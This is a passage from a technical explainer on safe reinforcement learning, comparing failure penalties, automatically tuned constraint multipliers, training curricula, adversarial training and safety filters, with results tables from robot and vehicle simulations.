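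In a Safety Gym task with a four-legged robot, the K_P term removed most of the oscillation when K_I was above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high when K_I was below 0.1, so the usable settings spanned a factor of 1,000. In all four tasks that Stooke and colleagues examined this way, the K_P term reduced total violations during training over a wide range of K_I. A very large K_I could also stop the oscillation without the K_P term, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward.

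Stooke and colleagues also dealt with two of the problems that large penalties cause. They trained a separate critic for the cost, so changing λ doesn't make the critics' estimates wrong. For the self-driving car, this critic would only have to predict a crash probability between 0 and 1, instead of a drop of a million points. They also divided the objective by 1 + λ, which keeps a large λ from causing oversized updates. Crashes are still rare with both changes, so a batch of episodes can contain too few of them to learn from.

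### How much tuning is left?

The controller has its own settings. Stooke and colleagues chose theirs by hand and took this as a sign that the method is easy to use. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a constrained-training software library, warns that users of the standard method often have to set the starting value and learning rate of λ themselves, and that results are sensitive to both. If either is too large, the agent may earn little reward, and if they are too small, it may break the limit.

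Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much λ matters by training robots on four navigation tasks with a wide range of fixed λ values. Averaging over ten runs, they looked for the value at which the average cost met a limit of 25. This value differed from task to task, and only values close to it gave a high return within the limit. They found no general rule for guessing the right value.

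The standard automatic update matched the best fixed multiplier on two of the tasks and beat it on the other two. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to training taking a different course when λ changes. One plausible reason is that λ can stay low while the agent is learning the task, much like the rising crash penalty that Knox and colleagues proposed. Similarly, in an earlier test reported in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), a learned multiplier led to fewer violations than the fixed weights it was compared with.

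The automatic update still oscillated, and the PID version was sensitive to its settings. In Spoor and colleagues' experiments, the PID version did not consistently beat the standard update on stability or performance. They conclude that it shifts the stability problem without solving it. The oscillation may matter less if all training happens in a simulator, because the designer can keep the best policy from any point in the run, but this requires testing the candidates thoroughly enough to detect rare failures.

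Several other recent papers report similar problems, though most of them propose a competing method and so have a reason to show the standard ones struggling:

- In *CSPO* (2026), a high starting λ often made agents trained with the standard update too cautious, while a low one led to long periods of violations or to oscillation.
- *LOCU* (2026) describes a task with several limits at once. The PID method followed the limits fairly steadily only in a narrow range of settings, which suggests that the wide range in Stooke and colleagues' tests may not carry over from one limit to several.
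- *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets an upper bound on λ by trying eight fixed values in each environment. The bound is the largest value up to which the agent keeps more than 75% of its unpenalised return. It came out at 1 in one environment, 10 in two others and 30 in the remaining two.

Theory also suggests that some tuning will be needed. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) shows that the version with the K_P and K_I terms is equivalent to a classical optimisation method with one strength setting. A higher setting damps oscillations and makes more solutions reachable, but too high a setting may slow training. The best value depends on the problem's properties at the solution, which nobody knows in advance.

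Some of this burden is easy to remove. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 10, λ must be 10 times larger to have the same effect. Stooke and colleagues avoided this by scaling the cost's part of each update to match the reward's part. Training then went almost identically with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10.

### Very low limits

Safety Gym experiments commonly use a cost limit of 25 per episode, so the robots are allowed to touch hazards regularly. For failures that should never happen, the natural limit is zero, but then the update can never lower λ, because any failure raises it and an episode without failures leaves it unchanged. In the example of the car that chooses its speed, no finite penalty makes the crash probability exactly zero, so λ would grow forever.

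*Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) reports that the methods that adjust λ became unstable and couldn't earn a reasonable reward when the limit in Safety Gym tasks was 0 instead of 25. The experiments that compared the Minmax penalty with constrained methods also used a limit of 0, which may have put the constrained methods at a disadvantage.

With a limit slightly above zero, automatic tuning has the same noise problem that makes large penalties difficult. Suppose the self-driving car may crash once in 100,000 trips, currently crashes once in 10,000, and needs a penalty of about a million points. For λ to reach that penalty in roughly 1,000 updates, η has to be about 10 million. But if each update uses 100 trips, a single crash makes the measured rate 1%, and λ jumps by 100,000 points. A much smaller η makes the jumps smaller, but λ then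 takes far longer to reach a million. Automatic tuning therefore needs as much evidence about rare crashes as tuning by hand.

### An average limit leaves room for disasters

A policy that meets its limit can still fail predictably in rare conditions. If the engine weakens in 5% of episodes and the limit is a 5% crash rate, the lander may burn late and crash every time the engine weakens. The safe flights offset these crashes, as they do in average return. A designer can set a separate limit for flights with a weak engine, but only after recognising weak engines as a danger.

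The average also hides how bad the worst episodes are when the cost can build up. *Saute RL* (2022) reports the spread of costs during training for a simulated car that has to reach goals in Safety Gym:

| Method | Task score | Average cost | Cost exceeded in 10% of episodes | Cost exceeded in 1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| λ adjusted by the standard update | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
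| λ adjusted by PID control | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Limit on the average of the worst episodes | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

PID control lowered the average cost by almost a third compared with no safety method, but made the worst 1% of episodes worse. Sauté, the paper's proposed method, adds the remaining cost budget to the state, so the agent can become more careful as the budget runs out. It nearly eliminated the cost, with a small loss in task score. But the designer still has to set the budget, and the results come from one simulated car whose hazards appear in almost every episode. A danger that occurs once in 10,000 episodes would barely affect any column of this table.

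### Learning the task before adding penalties

A second way to reduce tuning is to change when the penalties apply. Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, split the reward into a base part for completing the task and an auxiliary part for how the agent does it:

r = r_base + w × r_aux.

The agent first trains on the base part of the reward alone. It switches to the full reward once it has learned the task well enough, as measured by the critic's value estimates for the policy's actions. The program stores both rewards for every step, so the agent can reuse its early experience after the switch.

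Freitag and colleagues tested this on 15 movement tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulations, and added a penalty for large actions. They ran each method four times. The two-stage version matched or beat ordinary training in almost every case. On tasks such as making a simulated cheetah run, ordinary training sometimes failed completely, because the agent could collect most of its reward by avoiding effort. This is the same problem as with the parked car, and it is less likely to occur when the agent can already run. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers reset the network between the two stages, so the benefit came mainly from the skill learned in the first stage.

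The second test used a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The auxiliary part covered speed, smooth driving and staying near a planned path. At high values of w, robots trained in two stages reached the goal more often than those trained on the full reward from the start. The version based on SAC, a common training algorithm, kept a high success rate at all eight weights tested. Phasing in the auxiliary part instead of adding it all at once made little difference.

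These results don't show that a failure penalty works better when it is introduced late in training. The robot's reward contained no collision penalty in either stage, because Freitag and colleagues had found in earlier trials that including one mainly hindered exploration and didn't improve the final policy. They don't report adding the penalty only in the second stage, which would have been the most relevant test here. They also cite a 2024 study of self-driving trucks in which a three-stage reward curriculum had little effect.

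The designer also has to decide which terms belong in which stage, choose w and set the threshold for switching. In effect, the critic's estimate had to exceed 50 on the control suite, and 10 or 20 for the robot, depending on the algorithm. The threshold depends on the scale of the reward, so a designer who doubles all the rewards would have to change it too.

### Balancing hints against the real task

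In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2024) automate a different weight, the one that balances the reward for success against heuristic rewards. Heuristic rewards are hints, such as points for moving a robot's hand towards a door handle. An agent can exploit these hints, as the circling bicycle rider did.

Their method, HEPO, trains two policies side by side. One learns from the hints alone. The other learns from both rewards, under the constraint that it must do at least as well on the real task as the first. The reward for this second policy is

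(1 + α) × task reward + heuristic reward.

The weight α works like λ. It rises when the second policy does worse on the task than the first, and falls when the second does better. Each policy collects half of the training data and both learn from all of it, so the comparison needs no extra episodes.

Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on 29 simulated robot tasks, with five runs each. They scaled the results so that a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained only on the hints scores about 1. HEPO scored 1.13, compared with 0.84 for a fixed mix of the hint and task rewards and 0.17 for training on the task reward alone. Potential-based shaping scored 0.02, so its guarantee about the best policy didn't help the agent find that policy with limited training.

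They also asked 12 graduate students to write heuristic rewards for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. Across the 12 rewards, HEPO scored 0.94 and ordinary training on the same rewards scored 0.44. One student gave the penalty for large actions a weight of 1, where the original reward used 7.5. With that student's reward, HEPO scored 1.68 and ordinary training scored 0.30. HEPO can therefore compensate for some badly chosen weights, but it scored 0.07 or less with four of the 12 rewards, two of which rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet.

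HEPO does not limit failures. It only requires a policy to do as well as the hint-trained policy, even if the hint-trained policy crashes on one trip in 20. The task rewards in these tests measured distance travelled or whether the robot reached its goal. A designer could make the task reward count failures instead, but HEPO would still not specify how much risk is acceptable.

### Letting a program write the reward

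Language models can take over more of the work by writing the reward function as code. The best-known example is *Eureka* (2023), from researchers at Nvidia and several US universities. They gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, the source code of a simulated task and a short description of the goal. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate reward functions, and the program trained an agent with each one. The program then returned the candidate whose agent scored highest on the task to GPT-4, along with a record of how the value of each reward term had changed during training. GPT-4 used this feedback to write the next 16 candidates, for five rounds in total.

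The researchers compared Eureka's rewards with ones that human experts had written for 29 robot tasks, drawn from the same two collections that Lee and colleagues later used. Eureka's rewards did better on 83% of the tasks. Language models have improved greatly since then, so a new attempt would probably do even better. But the method automates the same trial and error that human designers use, and it tests each candidate reward with one training setup, so its rewards could overfit in the same way.

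The task score, which a person has to supply, determines which reward is selected. If the score measures only how far a robot walks, a fast walker that occasionally falls can outscore a slower one that never does. The language model may add a penalty for falling without being asked, but the penalty will be kept only if it improves the score. *DrEureka*, a 2024 successor aimed at real robots, adds a request for safe behaviour to the prompt. This makes safety terms more likely to appear, but it doesn't specify how many falls are acceptable.

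A second agent can also learn the reward without writing any code. In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with An Assistant Reward Agent* (Ma, Sima and colleagues, 2024), this agent observes each state and action and proposes a number to add to the reward. It learns which proposals lead the first agent to succeed more often. Ma and colleagues report better results than six other methods on tasks where the first agent earns 1 for success and 0 otherwise. A crash and a harmless timeout both score 0 under this signal, so it does not train the second agent to discourage crashes in particular. The designer still supplies the success signal and the range and weight of the added reward.

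### What the designer still decides

All of these methods still require human judgement, but constrained reinforcement learning makes that judgement easier because people set a limit on failures instead of a penalty. They can compare a limit of one crash in 100,000 trips with accident statistics, and they can discuss it without knowing how the car learns.

The definition of the cost then becomes the critical choice. If the lander's cost counts only crashes, a landing that bends a leg adds nothing to the cost, and λ will never rise to prevent it. Even with the right cost and limit, the learning rate of λ, its starting value and any controller settings still affect whether training succeeds. Choosing these settings for the training algorithm takes some of the expertise that automatic tuning was supposed to replace.

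## What does changing the training scenarios do that a penalty does not?

Changing how often a scenario comes up in training has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying every reward in that scenario by a fixed number. Ordinary training maximises average return, in which each scenario's return J(π, ψ) counts in proportion to its share of training, p_train(ψ). Suppose the designer multiplies each share by a weight w(ψ). The shares must still add up to 1, so the program divides them all by their new total, Z. Training then maximises

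(1/Z) · Σ w(ψ) · p_train(ψ) · J(π, ψ).

Z is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which one is best. Without Z, the expression is the original sum with J multiplied by w(ψ). Because J is a sum of rewards, the designer could get the same best policy by keeping the original shares and multiplying every reward in each scenario by w(ψ).

For the lander, giving flights with weak engines a weight of 2 raises their share of training from 5% to about 9.5%. This favours the same policy as doubling every term of the reward on those flights, including the terms for landing and fuel use. A failure penalty changes only the term for crashing.

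### Trade-offs between scenarios and within them

Suppose a delivery robot sometimes has to cross a wet floor that it can't tell from a dry one. If it walks normally on a wet floor, it falls. Walking carefully on a wet floor prevents the fall and earns 100 points more, but on a dry floor it earns 2 points less because it takes longer.

If 1% of the training floors are wet, careful walking gains an average of 0.01 × 100 = 1 point per episode and loses 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 points. The best policy therefore walks normally and falls on every wet floor. If 20% of the floors are wet, careful walking gains 20 points and loses 1.6, so it becomes the better policy. The two tie when just under 2% of the floors are wet.

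The trade-off exists only because the robot can't tell wet floors from dry ones. If it could detect the water, the best policy would be to walk carefully on wet floors and normally on dry ones, regardless of how often each appeared in training. Adding more wet floors would then only help the robot learn this policy sooner.

Suppose a stack of boxes blocks the robot's path. Pushing through them counts as a failure, but it is quick and earns 5 points, while a safe detour earns 3. Giving blocked paths ten times the weight changes the scores to 50 and 30, so pushing through still scores higher. The robot would push through even if boxes blocked its path in every training episode. A penalty of more than 2 points for hitting the boxes makes the detour score higher.

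A penalty would also solve the wet-floor problem. If 1% of floors are wet, subtracting more than 98 extra points for a fall makes careful walking worthwhile. In theory, a penalty can fix both problems, while changing the scenarios can fix only the first.

### More failures to learn from

Changing the scenarios helps by changing the experience the agent gets. Suppose the self-driving car crashes on one trip in 1,000, and all the crashes happen on icy roads, which the car meets on one trip in 500. If the simulator puts ice on half of the trips, the car crashes on one trip in four, and measuring the crash rate to within 10% takes about 300 trips instead of 100,000. The car also gets 250 times as much practice on ice.

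A designer can also add a scenario that training didn't include, such as an icy road. A penalty for crashing on ice has no effect if the car never drives on ice during training.

Both advantages depend on knowing which conditions are dangerous. A designer who hasn't thought of ice won't add more icy scenarios. Several methods therefore search for difficult scenarios automatically.

### Breeding scenarios that the agent fails

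Genetic curriculum, which Song and Schneider proposed as an alternative to penalties, searches for training scenarios using a method based on biological evolution. In the simulators they used, random numbers set the details of each scenario, such as the size of the next pit or the moment when an engine loses power. The program records these numbers as a sequence and can feed them back into the simulator to recreate the scenario. Sequences can have different lengths, so scenarios can become more complicated as the agent improves.

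At the start of each round of training, the program freezes the policy and tests it on 100 random scenarios. Any that the agent fails go into the training set and can become parents of new scenarios. The program creates these by crossover, which swaps a random section of one parent's sequence with a random section of another's. If the walking robot falls at some stairs on one course and at a pit on another, crossover could produce a course with both.

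Each scenario also has a 10% chance of mutation, which replaces a section with new random numbers. Without mutation, the search could only rearrange the obstacles it started with. The program tests the new scenarios, keeps those that the agent fails, and repeats this until it has 100 training scenarios, or 300 for the walking robot. The agent trains on these for one round, and then the search begins again with the updated policy.

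The method is meant to favour parents with short sequences, so that scenarios keep the parts that cause the failure and lose irrelevant ones. The formula in the paper gives a failed scenario of length L a weight of

1/(longest length − L + 1),

which would favour long sequences instead. This is probably a misprint, but anyone reproducing the method would have to decide which version to use.

Song and Schneider compared genetic curriculum with plain training and seven other methods on five tasks. In one task, the walking robot had to cross random obstacle courses. In the other four, the obstacles or terrain stayed the same but a motor or engine could weaken. The table gives failure rates with standard errors.

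| Task | Plain training | Best of the seven other methods | Genetic curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot, random obstacles (BipedalWalkerHardcore) | 10.20 ± 0.71% | 11.00 ± 1.27% | 3.96 ± 0.37% |
| Walking robot, weak motor | 3.62 ± 0.58% | 2.85 ± 0.40% | 2.16 ± 0.45% |
| Lander, weak engine | 5.19 ± 1.20% | 2.24 ± 0.90% | 0.64 ± 0.02% |
| Two-legged Walker, weak motor | 4.31 ± 1.00% | 3.85 ± 0.41% | 2.35 ± 1.11% |
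| One-legged Hopper, weak motor | 12.99 ± 3.52% | 8.69 ± 6.57% | 7.30 ± 2.79% |

Genetic curriculum had the lowest failure rate on every task. Its improvement over plain training is large and clear for the obstacle course and the lander. For the Walker and the Hopper, the difference could be due to chance, because it is small compared with the standard errors. The first two rows come from only three runs per method, because each run took one to two weeks. The other rows come from ten runs per method.

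### Why failures alone were not enough

The most informative test removed parts of the method one at a time on the obstacle course. It also measured the difference between consecutive training scenarios by counting the numbers the program would have to change, add or delete to turn one into the next.

| Training scenarios | Failure rate | Average difference between scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic curriculum | 3.96% | 10.60 |
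| Without mutation | 8.51% | 10.44 |
| Plain training on random scenarios | 10.20% | 22.65 |
| Without crossover | 17.63% | 20.92 |
| Random scenarios that the agent fails | 24.50% | 23.34 |
| One failed scenario at a time | 33.33% | 0 |

Training on randomly found failures more than doubled the failure rate compared with plain training. The weights in the formula can't explain this, since giving more weight to scenarios the agent fails should favour policies that solve them. The agent forgetting scenarios it had already solved isn't enough to explain it either, because genetic curriculum also trains only on failures.

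Song and Schneider think the difference comes from how similar the scenarios are. If the robot practises on several courses that share a difficult section, what it learns on one helps with the next. But the scenarios also have to cover enough of the possible courses. Without mutation, the scenarios were just as similar but less varied, and the failure rate was twice as high. The explanation fits the table, though these results have no error margins and crossover may help for other reasons.

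*A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) also found that the structure of the training sequence matters. An agent trained on a designed sequence of six environments reached a 100% success rate, while agents trained on 30 random sequences of the same length averaged at most 63%. Sorting the random sequences by complexity helped only slightly, so putting easier tasks first does not fully explain the gap.

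### What the search costs, and what the reward was already doing

Every method got the same number of training steps per round, but the comparison didn't count the steps used to test scenarios. Song and Schneider argue that testing takes less computation than training and can run in parallel. They also ran a comparison on the lander that counted every simulation step. In that comparison, genetic curriculum improved more slowly at first but kept improving after the other methods had levelled off.

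The search for failures gets harder as the agent improves. Song and Schneider chose a population of 100 because that was about the smallest in which random scenarios would include two or three failures to breed from. If a lander fails in 0.64% of scenarios, a random set of 100 will contain no failures more than half the time. A car that crashes once in 100,000 trips would need a far larger search. Rare failures are a problem for this method too, though it can look for them without updating the policy.

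The results also don't show that changing the scenarios can replace a penalty, because the rewards for the lander and the walking robot already included one, and no experiment tested a larger one. The walking robot loses 100 points if it falls and earns 300 or more for reaching the end, according to the Farama Foundation's *Bipedal Walker* documentation. The standard Hopper gets a point for every step it stays up, so if it falls it loses the points for the remaining steps, according to Gym Library. Song and Schneider used a version of Hopper from a different library, whose reward may differ.

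The walking robot clearly scored worse for falling than for finishing the course, so it never had to choose between a safe detour and a collision that earned more reward. If colliding with the boxes had earned more, genetic curriculum would have kept finding them and training on them, and the robot would have kept pushing through them.

### Training against an adversary

Another way to find difficult conditions is to train a second agent to cause them. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced RARL, in which an adversary pushes the robot with external forces. The adversary gains whatever the robot loses, so it learns to push where the robot is weakest, and the robot practises against these pushes. In the paper's experiments, this made robots more robust to disturbances and to differences between training and testing.

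In Song and Schneider's comparison, RARL did far worse than plain training. Its failure rate was 91% on the obstacle course, 74% on the lander, 79% on the Walker and 86% on the Hopper. It did reasonably well only on the walking robot with a weak motor, where it failed 6% of the time. Song and Schneider tried three values of one RARL setting and used the one that worked best across all the tasks. Tuning RARL more for each task might have helped, but the need for that tuning is itself a drawback.

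An adversary that is too strong prevents the agent from learning. If it can make every flight end in a crash, all of the lander's actions lead to roughly the same return, and the lander can't learn which are better. Training pushes the adversary toward such hopeless scenarios because they give it the highest score. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes adjusting the adversary's strength as one of the most challenging aspects of this kind of training. A disturbance that is too weak adds little robustness, and one that is too strong may make the task impossible.

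Limiting the adversary's strength doesn't solve every problem. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) cites earlier work that found RARL could be unstable even on simple control problems with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. The agent and the adversary keep changing in response to each other, so neither has a fixed problem to solve.

The agent may also learn to counter only one opponent. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) gives the example of a robot that learns to push back against a constant force. When the force disappears, the robot keeps pushing and may lose its balance. The paper found that new adversaries could exploit policies trained against a single adversary, and that policies trained against a population of adversaries were more robust.

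Researchers are still working on the stability problem. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) reports steadier training on four simulated movement tasks, with five runs each. After training, the researchers froze the agent and trained a new adversary to exploit it, which is a stricter test than reusing the adversary from training.

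### Adversaries that leave something to gain

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) argues that no fixed attack strength is right everywhere. An agent can recover from a strong attack in open terrain, but the same attack on a narrow bridge makes crossing impossible. If there is another route, a strong attack near the bridge can teach the agent to avoid it, but if the bridge is the only way across, the attack has to be mild enough for the agent to cross.

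Their method adjusts the strength in every state. A critic estimates the return the agent can still expect for each possible strength. The program then finds the strongest attack that leaves at least

(1 − α) × worst return + α × normal return,

where α is a number between 0 and 1. If the agent would normally earn 100 points and the strongest attack would leave it with 20, α = 0.6 means that it must still be able to earn 68. To gain experience with other strengths, the program then picks one at random from a distribution based on this limit.

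Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, by distorting its observations. They took a trained runner and continued training it under these attacks. Training with a constant attack strength made the runner robust only to attacks of about that strength, while random strengths gave broader protection. The method did better than both, and worked best with α = 0.6. The comparison used three runs per setting and measured return, not failures. They left attacks on the runner's movements for future work.

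The choice of α also determines how cautious the agent should be. In the simplified theory, a safer route is better if the reward it saves under the worst attack is more than α/(1 − α) times the reward it loses in normal conditions. With α = 0.6, a route that loses 10 points in normal conditions must save more than 15 under the worst attack. If the worst permitted attack destroys all reward everywhere, the best policy is the same as without attacks. The agent may then get better at recovering on the dangerous route, but it has no reason to choose a safer one.

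The designer therefore has to choose α and two limits on the attack strength instead of one fixed strength. Schott and colleagues picked the limits that gave the best results in their experiments.

### Looking for scenarios the agent could do better in

Unsupervised environment design, a different line of research, avoids hopeless scenarios by searching for scenarios with the largest regret instead of the lowest return. Regret is the difference between the best possible return in a scenario and the return the agent gets. The next table applies this to the lander, assuming that the late burn and the slow descent are the only policies and that a dead engine always leads to a return of −100.

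| Engine | Return of late burn | Return of slow descent | Regret of late burn | Regret of slow descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 280 | 265 | 0 | 15 |
| Weak | 80 | 265 | 185 | 0 |
| Dead | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that minimises return would always choose the dead engine, but one that maximises regret would not, because no policy could do any better with that engine. Against a lander that burns late, the regret-maximising adversary chooses the weak engine. The slow descent never has a regret above 15, so a lander that minimises its largest regret will descend slowly, however rare weak engines are.

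Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that, in theory, this approach guarantees an agent that can solve every solvable scenario if the search for the largest regret and the agent's training reach a balance in which neither can improve. The guarantee holds only if the rewards meet certain conditions, one of which is that an agent can't earn more in an impossible scenario than in one it has solved.

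The reward still matters, as in the example of the boxes. Pushing through them already earns the highest possible return, so its regret is zero, and a search for high-regret scenarios would not select that one. The designer first has to make failure score worse than success, for instance with a penalty.

Regret is also hard to measure, because nobody knows the best possible return in a complicated scenario. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced PAIRED, which estimates regret using a second agent. Both agents attempt each scenario several times, and the estimated regret is the second agent's best return minus the first agent's average. A third network learns to create scenarios where this estimate is large.

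Prioritised level replay (PLR) works without the extra networks. It generates random scenarios, scores each one and stores those with the highest scores. The agent then practises on the stored scenarios, with some preference for those it hasn't seen for a while. ACCEL also makes small random changes to high-scoring scenarios, much like the mutations in genetic curriculum.

Both usually rely on one of two scores. Positive value loss measures how much better the agent did than the critic predicted, leaving out the moments when it did worse. Maximum Monte Carlo subtracts the critic's estimates from the best return the agent has ever achieved in the scenario.

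### Scenarios the agent sometimes solves

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these scores find useful scenarios. The researchers collected 2,500 scenarios for a simulated robot that navigates among obstacles, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 100%. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the success rate, so it tended to favour scenarios that the agent could already solve. Positive value loss was somewhat better, but so noisy that it also gave high scores to scenarios the agent had mastered. The researchers suspect that the critic's estimates were too poor because the robot could see only part of its surroundings. In settings where they could calculate regret exactly, training on high-regret scenarios worked well.

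They proposed a simpler score called learnability. If the agent solves a scenario with probability p, its learnability is

p(1 − p).

Learnability is the chance that the agent succeeds, and so has something to learn from, multiplied by how much it could still improve. Learnability is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. It falls to 0.09 at success rates of 10% and 90%, and to zero when the agent always fails or always succeeds.

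Their method, Sampling for Learnability, typically tests the current policy on 5,000 random scenarios and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. The agent trains on a mixture of these and new random scenarios before the program repeats the search. The method did better than PLR, ACCEL and random scenarios in all four sets of tasks. Rutherford and colleagues also tested each agent on 10,000 solvable scenarios, then reran the few per cent where it did worst, because an agent can do badly in a scenario once through bad luck. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) has since adopted the learnability score.

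Learnability is less suitable for removing the last few failures. A scenario the agent solves 99% of the time scores only 0.0099, although a 1% crash rate is 1,000 times too high for a car allowed one crash in 100,000 trips. A scenario the agent always fails scores zero, even if a better policy could solve it. The lander that burns late and crashes with every weak engine would therefore get no extra practice with weak engines, whereas genetic curriculum would choose those flights. But some weak engines lose only a little power, so the lander would probably survive some of those flights and could learn from them first.

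Mead and colleagues studied a similar problem in mazes. In most random mazes the agent could walk straight to the goal, but in a few it first had to find a key and unlock a door. Positive value loss favours scenarios that go better than expected, while the hardest ones usually go worse. Maximum Monte Carlo needs at least one good attempt, which is unlikely in the hardest mazes. Mead and colleagues therefore use a score that compares the highest return the critic predicted with the return the agent went on to get, so it rises when an episode goes wrong after a promising start.

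They also built a generator that creates each part of the maze only when the agent is about to see it, so that the generator can learn which part caused the difficulty. The new score improved results for every method they tried, and the new generator's advantage was largest in big mazes. However, they set the score to zero for any maze the agent had never solved, because the critic might overestimate what was possible in it, so the method can still miss a failure that the agent never escapes.

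### Do these methods beat easier training?

*Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared 14 ways of choosing training terrain for five simulated four-legged robots, with five runs each. The robots couldn't see the ground and succeeded if they covered a set distance without falling. All 14 methods used the same training algorithm, and each robot kept its own reward, so only the terrain differed.

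The table gives success rates for one robot, the Unitree Go1. The mild terrain is random ground at a quarter of full difficulty, and the new terrain is stairs, slopes and other shapes the robot didn't train on.

| Training terrain | Mild terrain | New terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Random, full range | 34.9% | 30.2% |
| Random, always easy | 61.6% | 38.6% |
| Random, mixed difficulty | 61.2% | 42.5% |
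| Harder after success, easier after failure | 62.3% | 45.8% |
| PLR | 45.9% | 38.3% |
| Learnability score | 45.1% | 40.5% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% |
| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% |

Training only on easy ground, which requires no search, worked better on mild terrain than PLR, PAIRED or the learnability score, partly because easy ground resembles mild ground. On new terrain, it did worse than ACCEL and the terrain curriculum in the fourth row, which robotics researchers designed by hand. This curriculum makes the ground harder when at least half of a group of robots succeed, and easier when they cover too little distance.

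The hand-designed curriculum was among the best methods in 13 of 20 comparisons (four kinds of test for each of the five robots). ACCEL was among the best in 11, and PAIRED in only one. Random terrain from the full range was never among the best, even when the test terrain came from the same range. These robots did better when they started with something easier, although with perfect learning an agent should do best on average if its training matches the test.

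Gilewicz and colleagues counted a method among the best if its result wasn't significantly worse than the top method's. With only five runs each, a very erratic method could qualify because its results varied too much to show that it was worse. The ranking also varied by robot. On Boston Dynamics' Spot, all 14 methods were within 3.8 percentage points of each other on mild terrain.

### Instability without a large penalty

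Changing the scenarios doesn't guarantee stable training. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained agents with PLR on Kinetix, a large family of physics puzzles. In the most complex puzzles, PLR kept choosing scenarios that the agent rarely solved. Meanwhile, the agent's network weights kept growing, and the critic became worse at predicting which situations would lead to high returns.

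These problems can reinforce each other because PLR uses the critic to choose the agent's next training scenarios. A poor critic may lead to poor scenarios, which give the agent less to learn from. Large penalties cause similar trouble for the critic.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues changed the agent in two ways but kept the same rule for choosing scenarios. They limited the size of the network's weights, and they had the critic predict probabilities for a range of possible returns instead of a single number, which makes large errors less disruptive. Together, these changes improved results with PLR, ACCEL and the learnability score. On the simplest puzzles, they also extended training with PLR from two to five billion steps. The ordinary agent's return fell during the extra training, while the modified agent's kept rising.

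The changes also helped agents that trained on purely random scenarios, so the choice of scenarios wasn't the only cause of the instability. The experiments covered one family of tasks and one training algorithm, PPO. They didn't include failure penalties, although a critic that is less sensitive to large errors could plausibly help with those too.

### What these methods leave to the designer

Song and Schneider object that adversaries, like penalties, often need expert supervision. Some of the other methods need it too. POET, one of their baselines, evolves scenarios together with agents and needs limits on how easy or hard a scenario may be. For three of the tasks, Song and Schneider set these limits by finding where the return began to rise and where it levelled off on training curves. Two other baselines needed a hand-built, fixed-length description of the scenarios.

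Other methods seem to need less tuning. Changing the mutation rate made little difference to genetic curriculum, and the terrain curriculum for four-legged robots used the same rows of difficulty for every robot. Rutherford and colleagues found default settings for their method that worked well across different tasks, though they still adjusted them for each one. None of these experiments included a failure penalty tuned for the same amount of time, so they can't show which approach takes less work.

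Every method also needs a designer to decide what can vary and by how much. Genetic curriculum can combine the obstacles and engine faults in the simulator, but it can't generate a fuel leak that nobody programmed. Choosing the range can be difficult even for known dangers. Gilewicz and colleagues used one robot to set the range of their terrain, so that the terrain would be neither trivial nor mostly impossible. At full difficulty, the best method solved 43.5% of scenarios with that robot, but no method solved more than 5% with three of the other four robots.

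## When has penalising failure produced robust behaviour?

Agents trained with penalties can become very reliable, but the penalty for failure is rarely the only reason. In the best-documented successes, the agent was also penalised for coming close to failure, imitated human driving, or practised in situations its designers chose for their difficulty. A few of these experiments removed one part of the training at a time, which gives some idea of how much the penalty contributed.

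### Learning to avoid collisions without having any

Vaaler, Husa and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation*, trained a simulated ship without any collisions. The ship, a 1:70 scale model of a supply vessel, had to follow a path past randomly placed obstacles. A safety filter checked every action the policy proposed by predicting the ship's motion over the next 25 seconds. If the action would have brought the ship too close to an obstacle, the filter replaced it with the most similar safe action.

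The filter prevented every collision, so the agent never received the collision penalty. It could still receive two others. One was proportional to how much the filter changed the agent's action. The other was based on distances measured by a simulated laser sensor (LiDAR). This penalty grew as an obstacle came closer or approached faster, and obstacles straight ahead counted most.

Vaaler and colleagues switched the filter off after a million training steps to find out what the agent itself had learned. They then tested four versions of the agent in 100 random environments with stationary obstacles.

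| Penalties during training | Test episodes without a collision |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| Filter corrections only | 94% |
| LiDAR risk only | 99% |
| Both | 99% |

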